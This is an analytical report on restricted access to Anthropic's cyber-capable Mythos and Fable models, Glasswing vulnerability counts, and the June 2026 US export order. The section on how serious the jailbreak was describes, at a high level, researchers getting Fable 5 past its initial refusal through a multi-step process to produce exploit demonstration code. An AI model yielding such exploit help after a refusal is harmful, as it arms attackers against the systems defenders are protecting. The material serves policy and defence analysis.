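The largest published figure for Glasswing's results, from October, is at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities, which members found in their own systems between April and July, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders*. Anthropic considers this an undercount because it covers only some of the members. Anthropic and its partners found more than 33,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity.

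The members and Anthropic supplied these numbers, and outsiders cannot check them while the details remain private. The total also doesn't show how much Mythos Preview added, because there is no comparison with what the same teams would have found using a public model and the same effort. Large companies with security teams find many flaws in any four months, and these companies had a new tool, free credits and a reason to look harder than usual.

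*Project Glasswing*, Anthropic's update of 22 May 2026, reports that several members estimated they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which runs much of the internet's traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and its team thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Mozilla's figures come closest to a comparison between models, although the two versions contain different code and Mozilla may have spent more time on the second search.

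### How many flaws were repaired

A flaw that someone has found but not fixed is still dangerous. The best evidence on repairs comes from a separate part of the project, in which Anthropic itself scanned open-source software. After the model flags a possible flaw, an outside security firm usually tries to reproduce it and writes a report for the maintainers. Maintainers can also ask for unchecked findings. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals on a dashboard, and Openwall (2026), a security project, preserved the 22 May totals on its mailing list.

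| Open-source scanning | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws the models had flagged | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6 per cent | 12 per cent |

The share doubled in just over five months but was still low. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, had already concluded from the May figures that finding flaws was no longer the main difficulty, and Anthropic agreed. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. A serious bug took two weeks to patch on average.

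The patch rate is approximate. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports straight to maintainers without an outside check, so some may describe flaws that are not real. Maintainers may also have fixed some flaws without announcing it. But a patch protects only the people who install it, and the dashboard does not measure installation. Anthropic disclosed in *About this dashboard* (2026) that its November totals for reports were lower than October's because many reported findings had turned out to be duplicates.

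By May, people had reviewed 1,752 open-source findings that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical in severity. They confirmed 90.6 per cent as real flaws, but only 62.4 per cent as high or critical. SiliconANGLE mistakenly reported 90.6 per cent as the share that deserved the rating.

About three weeks after the dashboard's launch, Garrity examined the public record behind it in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities. He found details of only 27 fixed flaws, although Anthropic had counted 88 with public advisories. In several cases the patch was older than Anthropic's report, so maintainers may have found the flaw themselves or heard about it from someone else. In one case, Aisle had found and fixed a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, well before Anthropic reported it. If defenders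 without Mythos Preview were finding the same flaws, attackers without it might have been as well. That possibility makes early repair more urgent, but it also means that restricting access deserves less credit.

Anthropic's figures do not show how many of the members' 129,000 vulnerabilities were patched. The members probably did better than the open-source projects, since a company can assign paid staff to its own code. Palo Alto Networks put over five times as many patches as usual into one release. Customers of Claude Security, an Anthropic product that scans code, patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks using a public model, Opus 4.7. Anthropic attributed their speed largely to their ownership of the code. Repair seems to depend more on who is responsible for the software than on which model found the flaw.

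### Access by unauthorised users

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (21 April 2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained unauthorised access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced Glasswing, and had used it regularly since. Bloomberg based this on documents and one person who asked not to be named.

Fortune (2026) reports that the group reached the model by guessing where it was hosted, using one member's access as a contractor for Anthropic and information that hackers had taken from another company. Anthropic told Bloomberg that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that Anthropic had found no evidence of any effect on its own core systems.

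Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) repeats Bloomberg's finding that the group had not used the model for cybersecurity. If so, the incident did little direct harm, but not because of the restriction, since the group could apparently have asked for exploits and chose not to.

The intruders came in through a supplier, so Anthropic's judgement of its partners was not at fault. Hurel and colleagues' warning about stolen credentials applies to everyone who can reach a restricted model, including the developer's own contractors, and each expansion adds more such people. Justin Beals, head of the security company Strike Graph, told SiliconANGLE that organisations cleared to use these models become "high-value targets", and he wanted them checked continuously after admission.

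### A head start for defenders or an advantage for incumbents

Anthropic argues that Glasswing lets defenders repair the most widely used software before attackers get an equally capable model. It expects other developers to have such models soon, and warns that they may release them without safeguards. In June it estimated that this would take 6 to 12 months. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), which Anthropic published in August, calls this period a "window of time". A fix to Linux or Firefox also protects the many users who aren't Glasswing members. Willison (2026) accepted the argument on the day of the launch, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

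Critics objected to who received the head start and who decided. The consultancy ABI Research thought it practical to begin with the largest software and security vendors, because flaws in their products would do the most damage, but warned that this entrenched their advantage over smaller competitors. It added that the programme largely left out governments. Tech Policy Press pointed out that Anthropic had consulted no civil society group or labour union, and had turned to companies that profit from AI development. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, expressed the broader fear in the title of its article, *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*.

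The objection is strongest for companies that sell security, such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which for months could use a model that a small competitor could not buy. Members also began under confidentiality agreements, which Tech Brew reports they had requested themselves. Most of what they learned stayed inside the programme until Anthropic loosened the terms so that they could share findings and methods with outsiders.

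Small software companies were at a disadvantage too. Few of them write code whose failure would affect 100 million people, but many have staff who could have repaired the flaws the model found. Independent researchers had no general way to get access, and most countries had no known member. Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools, while Glasswing had admitted about 200.

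Open-source maintainers already had more vulnerability reports than they could handle, and giving thousands more researchers access to Mythos Preview would have added to them. Exclusion probably did the most harm where the person searching for flaws could also fix them. A programme that chose members partly for their ability to fix code might have admitted more small firms than one that chose them by how many people an attack could affect.

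OpenAI at first criticised Anthropic's approach, then adopted a similar restriction. On 7 May it opened a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer safeguards, to vetted defenders responsible for critical infrastructure. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) cites a source who said GPT-5.5-Cyber was roughly as capable as Mythos Preview. Anthropic's lead over its closest competitor was therefore about a month, much shorter than the 6 to 12 months Anthropic expected many other companies to need. Defenders kept their head start, because OpenAI also withheld its least restricted version from the public. The head start will last until a developer releases a similarly capable model without restricting it, and neither company controls when that happens.

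OpenAI's change of course supports the view that some restriction was reasonable. The complaint about power remains, since two private companies were now choosing who could defend themselves with the best tools. Schneier on Security argued that such decisions are more than one company's responsibility, and called for independent audits and funded access for academic and civil-society researchers. Anthropic made the first two rounds of admissions itself, though it had suggested at launch that an independent body might eventually take over such work. That body would be similar to the neutral release board in the 2021 Stanford report.

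In August Anthropic began letting Enterprise customers use Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, to scan code they owned through Claude Security, without giving them direct access to the model. Customers receive a description of each flaw, a severity rating and a suggested fix, but cannot give the model other instructions. This combines a fairly loose access restriction with a tight output control. An attacker could still use a description of a flaw, so the arrangement depends on customers owning the code they submit. In October Anthropic merged Glasswing into a broader programme with three tiers of access, and existing members could keep using their existing models without a new review.

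## The June 2026 order barring foreign nationals

Three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model. The order of 12 June 2026 restricted access, but it was a response to a report that Fable 5's output controls had failed. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it shut both models down for everyone. The government lifted the order on 30 June.

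### From Amazon's report to the shutdown

A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had informed the government about the release several times beforehand and that officials had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). CEPA, a Washington think tank, says the US and the UK reviewed Fable 5 before its launch.

On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon called administration officials about a report by its researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so officials had some reason to take the warning seriously. At least five other companies called that evening or the next morning.

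Accounts of the Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing only a "national security threat". Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* cites a Wall Street Journal report that President Trump approved the decision himself. Chow's *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (2026) reports, from the company's statement, that the letter reached Anthropic at 5.21 p.m. By about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

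In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to obtain an individual licence before exporting either model to any country, or to any "foreign person" wherever they were. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the wording and notes that he did not say why the restrictions were necessary. Although formally a licensing requirement, the order worked as a ban because it took effect at once and Anthropic had no licence.

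### Why a rule about foreigners stopped everyone

Anthropic said it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Nationality is harder to establish than location, which a provider can estimate from a user's internet connection. The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, so blocking connections from abroad would not have been enough.

Anthropic would have needed to know each user's immigration status as well as their citizenship, because lawful permanent residents of the United States are not foreign persons under the definition Lutnick used. A passport check would not have distinguished a German engineer in Seattle with permanent residence, who could have kept using Fable 5, from a German colleague on a temporary visa, who could not.

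Many requests also reach the model without anyone logging in to Anthropic. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's advice to businesses, notes that customers build models into internal tools, sales platforms and autonomous agents. Anthropic may then know which company sent a request but not which employee. A US company could break the rule if one foreign employee used a tool that called Fable 5 in the background.

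The order also applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that even a much narrower control, covering only the model's weights, might have excluded some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

### The deemed-export rule

Export controls began with goods that leave the country, but people can also take knowledge abroad. US regulations therefore count any release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. Lawyers call this a deemed export. Under this rule, a chip company in California that shows controlled designs to a visiting Chinese engineer has exported them to China.

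Commerce normally changes such rules by publishing a proposal and inviting comments. It can avoid the delay by sending an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for certain transactions. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China. Before this order, it had never used one to cover every foreigner in the world.

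Lutnick relied on a regulation covering exports that might serve the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia, and on a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities give some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but finds no precedent for using that worry to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

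Both provisions also assume that using a model counts as exporting it, which is doubtful. A user sends a prompt and receives an answer, while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. Commerce's export bureau advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which would hardly have been necessary if the controls already covered it.

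The government could reply that a model's answers reveal the model, because a competitor can collect enough of them to train a copy. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* counters that the deemed-export rule exempts object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a patient engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of copying a model through its answers probably does not make those answers a controlled release.

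Rozenshtein describes a better argument for the government. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and an answer that helps someone build a cyberattack tool might qualify. Anthropic does send answers to its users. But this argument supports a control on dangerous answers, and it supports a ban on all foreign access only if Anthropic's filters cannot be trusted to stop those answers. The legal question then depends on the technical question of how badly the filters had failed. Harvard Law Review objects that the letter named the models themselves and no particular outputs.

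Legion LegalTech, a US company whose Canadian developers work from Canada, sued on 23 June, asking a federal court in Washington to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). According to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, Legion argued that no existing export category covers access to a model hosted in the cloud. The government lifted the order a week later.

### How serious was the jailbreak?

Lutnick gave no reasons in his letter, so the government's case comes from what officials and advisers said afterwards. David Sacks, an adviser to the president, wrote that a partner trusted by both sides had broken the guardrails separating Fable 5 from the unrestricted cyber abilities of Mythos 5. He described the jailbreak as making a cyber weapon operable. In his account, as summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*, the administration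 asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and acted "reluctantly" after he refused.

The order may have had another motive. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cites one unnamed person who said officials suspected a China-linked group had gained access to the model. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) adds that the evidence for this was unclear and that Anthropic said the White House had never raised it.

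The fullest independent description of Amazon's report comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and got her copy from Anthropic. In CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, she says the researchers asked Fable 5 and two other Claude models to review open-source code with known flaws. Fable 5 refused at first, but the researchers then used a manual, multi-step process to get it to write scripts that test whether a patch works. Moussouris considers this everyday work for defenders, not a bypass.

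Anthropic concedes slightly more, saying that the researchers bypassed the safeguards and that the model identified several vulnerabilities and wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. The two descriptions are compatible, because testing a patch usually means trying the attack again to see whether it still works.

Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models and reports that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models. The company ran these tests itself and had a strong interest in the result. Dozens of security practitioners had made a similar claim in an open letter two weeks earlier, naming some of the same models.

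If the tests are right, Amazon's researchers obtained nothing they could not have found elsewhere. It is still unclear what a more determined attacker could have obtained with the same technique, although Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos. There was reason to worry about the filters, since the UK AI Security Institute's testers had also got past them on single questions within hours. Still, neither description of the report includes anything resembling an operable cyber weapon. Both descriptions come from Anthropic or from someone it chose to brief, so a fuller account from the government could change this conclusion.

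Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export bureau, did not supply one when he testified to a House committee in July. He said the order rested on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call", as S&P Global (2026) reports. Asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the department that tests advanced models.

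### A broken filter and a rule about passports

If Sacks was right about the jailbreak, it would have worked for anyone who knew it, whatever their nationality. If Anthropic had been able to keep Fable 5 running for Americans only, an American criminal could have used the jailbreak as easily as before, while a hospital's security team in Canada would have lost a model it used for repairs.

The order also covered Mythos 5, whose approved users had no cyber blocks to bypass, so a jailbreak of Fable 5 did not make Mythos 5 more dangerous in their hands. Including it makes more sense if officials were worried about who could access such abilities, as the report about China suggests. In that case the order was far too broad, because it shut out all foreign nationals, including Canadians and Japanese, to stop a Chinese group, and Anthropic already prohibited use from China.

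Officials seem to have chosen this remedy to get the model switched off quickly, which they had asked for on the Friday morning. Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims* relays a report that they saw export controls as the fastest way to limit misuse while Anthropic dealt with the problem. An executive order of 2 June had set up only a voluntary review of new models and, as Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* notes, had disclaimed mandatory licensing. But Commerce already had the power to restrict foreigners at short notice. On this reading, officials sorted users by nationality because that was the category the law gave them, rather than because they thought nationality was the problem.

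The way the dispute ended supports this reading. Anthropic worked with the government to train an additional classifier aimed at the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The figure covers only one known technique, so it does not show how well the classifier would work against a new one. Anthropic admits that the classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but gives no figure.

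CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the change. Anthropic reports that they agree both versions are "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards whose supposed failure had led to the order.

Axios reported in *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* that it was unclear what Anthropic had changed to keep foreign nationals out. Anthropic's account mentions no such change. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July with a stricter filter for everyone, including Americans, although the order had been about nationality.

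Anthropic also made several commitments to the government:

- Designated agencies will get earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help test them.
- Anthropic will tell officials promptly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and will show them its reports on attackers before publication.
- It will set up teams for joint research and give the government computing power for testing.
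- It will work towards a shared, voluntary security standard for all developers of advanced models.

The word "voluntary" needs some qualification. When a congressman asked what would make the next company cooperate, Kessler said that developers now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models.

### Scoring the next jailbreak

Much of the argument in June was about whether one jailbreak was trivial or serious, and the industry had no agreed way to decide. When the order ended, Anthropic proposed four criteria for judging severity, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Anthropic later expanded them into a scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, which it describes as an early draft.

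| Criterion | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Weaker public models can do the same | It significantly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | How many kinds of attack the technique works for | One vulnerability only | Many targets and tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort separates the technique from a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
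| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or kept confidential | Already public |

The assessor adds up the four scores and converts the total into a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Assessors may raise the calculated level, for example when no quick repair is possible, but may not lower it. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the scale to CVSS, which security teams have used for two decades to rate software flaws.

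If one accepts Anthropic's tests, Amazon's report would score zero for capability gain, because weaker models could do the same, and the other three criteria would not matter. Sacks would presumably have scored it much higher. The scale alone could not have settled that disagreement, but it would have narrowed it to whether other models reproduce the results, which a neutral laboratory could check.

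Capability gain depends on what else is available at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw before anyone else could find it would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell. Scoring this way is sensible for deciding how urgently to respond, since blocking one model achieves little if attackers can use another. It also means jailbreaks of one developer's model are rated less severe whenever a competitor releases a capable model with weak safeguards. Anthropic does not say who would do the scoring when a developer and a government disagree.

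### Nationality as a proxy for risk

In its description of Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic itself says that who is asking matters for the most dangerous cyber work, because an intrusion can be a legitimate test or a crime depending on who carries it out and under what authorisation. Nationality is almost no evidence of authorisation, since a French tester may have a signed contract and an American may be breaking into a company's network without permission.

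Nationality might still be some evidence of ties to a hostile government. But nearly all foreign users have no such ties, and an intelligence service that wanted Fable 5 could recruit an American or steal an American's login. A rule that treats all foreigners alike ignores which country they come from, the most useful part of that evidence. The deemed-export rule assigns each release to a particular country, whereas Lutnick's worldwide requirement applied regardless of country.

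Under the order, two engineers with the same job, employer and security training would have had different rights to the same tool if only one was a foreign national. The foreign engineer could not have gained access by showing what they used it for, because Anthropic had to request the licence. By 26 June the government had moved away from nationality as the test. Lutnick's second letter let the foreign employees of Anthropic and of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

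Companies also complained of unequal treatment. The order did not cover GPT-5.5, which had matched Mythos Preview's first result in the UK institute's simulated network attack. An official told Axios that other models did not reach the bar Mythos had set. Just Security reports speculation that the government was singling Anthropic out, given that the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk in February.

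Allied governments and companies lost a defensive tool when everyone else did. The British government had reviewed Fable 5 before its release, but its staff still counted as foreign persons. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, argues that Europeans should not read the order as a deliberate "kill switch" against allies, since it may have been a legitimate or merely disproportionate response to a security concern. Intent matters less to a business that has suddenly lost its software. Kohli (2026), in *The AI Kill Switch, And Why Sovereign AI Just Became Non-Negotiable*, concluded for India that countries need their own AI.

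In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, William Reinsch, who once ran US export controls, recognises a pattern from strict controls on night-vision equipment, commercial satellites and encryption, which he recalls pushed buyers towards other suppliers and other countries towards making their own. He also sees a risk in looser controls, because technology sold freely ends up in China and Russia one way or another. Foreign researchers, like foreign buyers, can go elsewhere, and Rozenshtein warns that a lasting control of this kind would make it very difficult for US laboratories to hire the foreign talent they depend on.

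### The case for speed

When a government believes a dangerous tool has just become public, there are good reasons to let it act without waiting for a consultation and explain later. If Amazon's technique had really given anyone with an account Mythos-level abilities, each day of delay would have given attackers more exploits, and nobody can recall an exploit once the model has written it. Officials may also have intelligence that they cannot publish.

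The reasons for the order do not justify everything that happened in June. Anthropic could have repaired the flaw sooner if officials had described it, but a source at the company says they did not. Kessler confirmed that the letter had no interagency review. The State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications, did not have to approve it. It took 18 days to restore Fable 5, although the models had been shut down in hours.

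Four House members from both parties sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) asks, among other things, what evidence the department had, whether it had tested other models against the same standard, whether Anthropic had received the facts and a chance to fix the problem, and what would end the restriction. An emergency might excuse late answers about the evidence and the testing of other models, but Anthropic needed the other answers immediately to comply.

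Days before the order, Amodei had argued that government should be able to block a model that outside assessors find unacceptably dangerous, with safeguards against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The two sides therefore disagreed more about how the government had used such a power than about whether it should exist. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could identify the technical features that worry it and publish a control on any model that has them. Other developers would then know whether the control covered their models, though writing it would take time. Briefly suspending Fable 5's cybersecurity answers for all users would have been as quick as the letter and would have targeted the reported fault much more directly, but it is unclear whether any existing law allowed Commerce to order this.

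## Government approval of each customer

On 2 June 2026, ten days before the government barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary scheme for how officials and developers should handle such models before release. By the end of the month, the administration, instead of the developers, was deciding case by case which customers could use the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

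### What the order provides

The White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, deals with the cyber capabilities of AI models. It requires officials to develop a classified set of tests and decide how well a model must do on them to count as a "covered frontier model". After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models qualify.

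The officials had 60 days to design a framework with developers, under which a developer can choose to:

- ask the government whether a model it is building is covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners"
- work with the government to select the trusted partners that get early access.

Under the order's text, the 30 days come before the first outside partners receive the model, so the public could wait considerably longer. Some news reports instead described the 30 days as coming before public release. The government had earlier considered a 90-day review, according to Mondaq's legal commentary *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity*.

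The order gives no criteria for choosing partners beyond the aims of promoting secure innovation and protecting critical infrastructure. Elsewhere it calls on officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. Most of these institutions are far smaller than the organisations Anthropic chose for Project Glasswing.

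Two clauses limit the order's legal effect. One states that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance, though the government can still use its powers under other laws, as the Commerce Department did ten days later. The other states that the order creates no rights enforceable against the government in court, so an organisation left off a partner list could not rely on the order to challenge its exclusion.

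### The first approved customers

Officials had influenced partner lists before the order. According to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits*, which cites the Wall Street Journal, the White House rejected an earlier Anthropic plan to give Mythos Preview to about 70 more companies. Officials were concerned about security, and they also thought that Anthropic was short of computing power and that more users could limit the government's own access. Anthropic later expanded Glasswing, on the day Trump signed the order.

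On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, then its most capable model, to about 20 unnamed customers. It had planned to open the model to everyone, but wrote that it was starting with a limited preview at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period", according to a memo quoted by Park in *The Federal Gate*. OpenAI's own wording, that the partners' participation "has been shared with the government", could also mean that it had merely sent officials a list. The Next Web (2026) called the release the first launch of a frontier model by an American company under a government-managed access list.

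The restriction applied in addition to output controls. OpenAI described Sol's safeguards as its strongest yet and, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), judged that the model did not cross the company's risk threshold. The newsletter item *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* explains that approved organisations could use versions with relaxed safeguards, while everyone else had to wait even for the filtered versions. They also had to wait for two cheaper models released alongside Sol. OpenAI described one of these, Terra, as roughly equal to its existing GPT-5.5 at half the price. If so, withholding Terra kept little new capability from attackers.

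A few hours after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said that the government had allowed it to restore Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. *Anthropic Gets Govt Approval to Restore Mythos 5 Access* (Edwards, 2026) reports that these were selected US organisations. Fable 5 stayed offline until the government lifted the foreign-national order four days later. Officials thus let users they knew have the less restricted version before they let unknown users have the filtered one. This order makes sense if they trusted the list of approved users more than the filters, but it left most defenders with neither model.

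On 8 July, the administration gave OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch of GPT-5.6, according to an Axios report quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The limited preview had lasted 12 days, so the direct harm to excluded customers was probably small. But OpenAI said it did not want this kind of access process to become the "long-term default".

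### Was approval voluntary?

CNBC reported on 17 July, citing two unnamed people, that the administration was moving to take over decisions about who could use the most powerful models. The report concerned Gold Eagle, a new government programme that works with private companies to find and fix software flaws.

Accounts of the CNBC report differ on whether this had already happened. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, writes that the partner lists for Glasswing and for Daybreak, OpenAI's similar programme, "now require government approval". Others are more cautious. Quartz (2026) says Gold Eagle "would" create a central body to approve partners, and Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control Over Who Gets OpenAI and Anthropic’s Most Powerful* says future releases "could" require approval. A Greek article, Reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ παίρνει στα χέρια του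 την «πύλη» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, says the requirement depends on whether the government carries out the plan. The evidence therefore supports the claims that the government approved particular lists in June and that there was a plan to make approval routine, but it is weaker on whether a standing requirement existed by mid-July.

A White House official denied to CNBC that the administration approves releases. The Romanian report *Casa Albă îşi extinde controlul asupra accesului la cele mai avansate modele*, in Income Magazine, has the fullest version of the denial, which is that participation in government testing is voluntary and companies decide when and how widely to release their models. This is hard to reconcile with Altman's memo from three weeks earlier, unless "voluntary" means only that OpenAI could legally have refused.

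OpenAI probably could have refused, since no published rule required it to seek approval. But the government had forced its main competitor's models offline two weeks before, and OpenAI could expect similar treatment. The lawyers writing for Mondaq had already warned that national-security scrutiny and reputational damage could make participation nearly mandatory. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to agree, because it thought a limited preview was the best route to a wide release within weeks. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI told customers it was working with officials on a "repeatable process" for later models.

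### The August framework

The administration finished the framework at the start of August and discussed it with developers at the White House on 4 August. An official confirmed this to CBS News but would not describe the framework's contents (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The administration did not publish the framework, so what outsiders know comes from people who attended the meeting or heard about it.

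Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, gives the most detailed account. The framework reportedly covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities that pose "national-security risks", though a person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined either term. A developer may submit a nearly finished model for up to 30 days of review by officials from several parts of the administration. During that time, the model stays in a high-security environment that logs all access, and even the developer's employees have limited use of it.

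The framework appears to leave out open-weight models, as Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) also report in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. Developers of these models would avoid the delay, but some told Nolan they feared customers would prefer closed models that looked government-approved.

These reports give much more detail on how the government tests a model than on how it chooses customers. The list of trusted partners is secret, and it is unclear who can join it or how. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

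Critics from different political camps reached similar conclusions. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime", and the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, used almost the same words. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who co-sponsors a bipartisan bill on frontier AI, had said of the June approvals: "No law. No process. No oversight."

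### Customer approval in the autumn

In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK AI Security Institute, which tests models for safety, until US agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the request, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Anthropic did not give the institute Claude Mythos 5.1, saying the model was available only to a set of US organisations. Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the institute had still tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

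The administration dropped the request in October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The change let developers share models with British testers again, but it did not help foreign companies that wanted to use a model.

The institute's access matters because it had published some of the best independent evidence on Mythos Preview and Fable 5. Its US counterpart, formerly CAISI, had by then stopped publishing research. Former officials told the Associated Press that the US body's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*, 2026). Outsiders therefore had less evidence for judging whether a model was dangerous enough to justify a customer list.

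No public announcement ended customer approval or turned it into a published rule. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes membership of the trusted-partner programme as highly sought after and poorly understood outside the administration. The government also continued to help review applicants for the highest tier of access for security professionals. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a voluntary accord on internal controls and independent audits that six companies signed with the White House at the end of September. The deadlines that followed in December, listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), concern audits, board reviews and how models behave, but none concerns how the government selects customers.

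### Secret criteria and no appeal

*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary by Louise Marie Hurel for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, makes the most developed argument against this system. It appeared in June, before the framework was finished. Hurel accepts that the most capable models raise security concerns and that giving some users more access than others can be reasonable, but she objects to how governments and companies choose those users.

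The criteria are not public, so a developer does not know in advance which result on a classified test will make its model "covered", and a company that wants early access does not know what would make it a trusted partner. Organisations outside Glasswing did not know Anthropic's criteria either.

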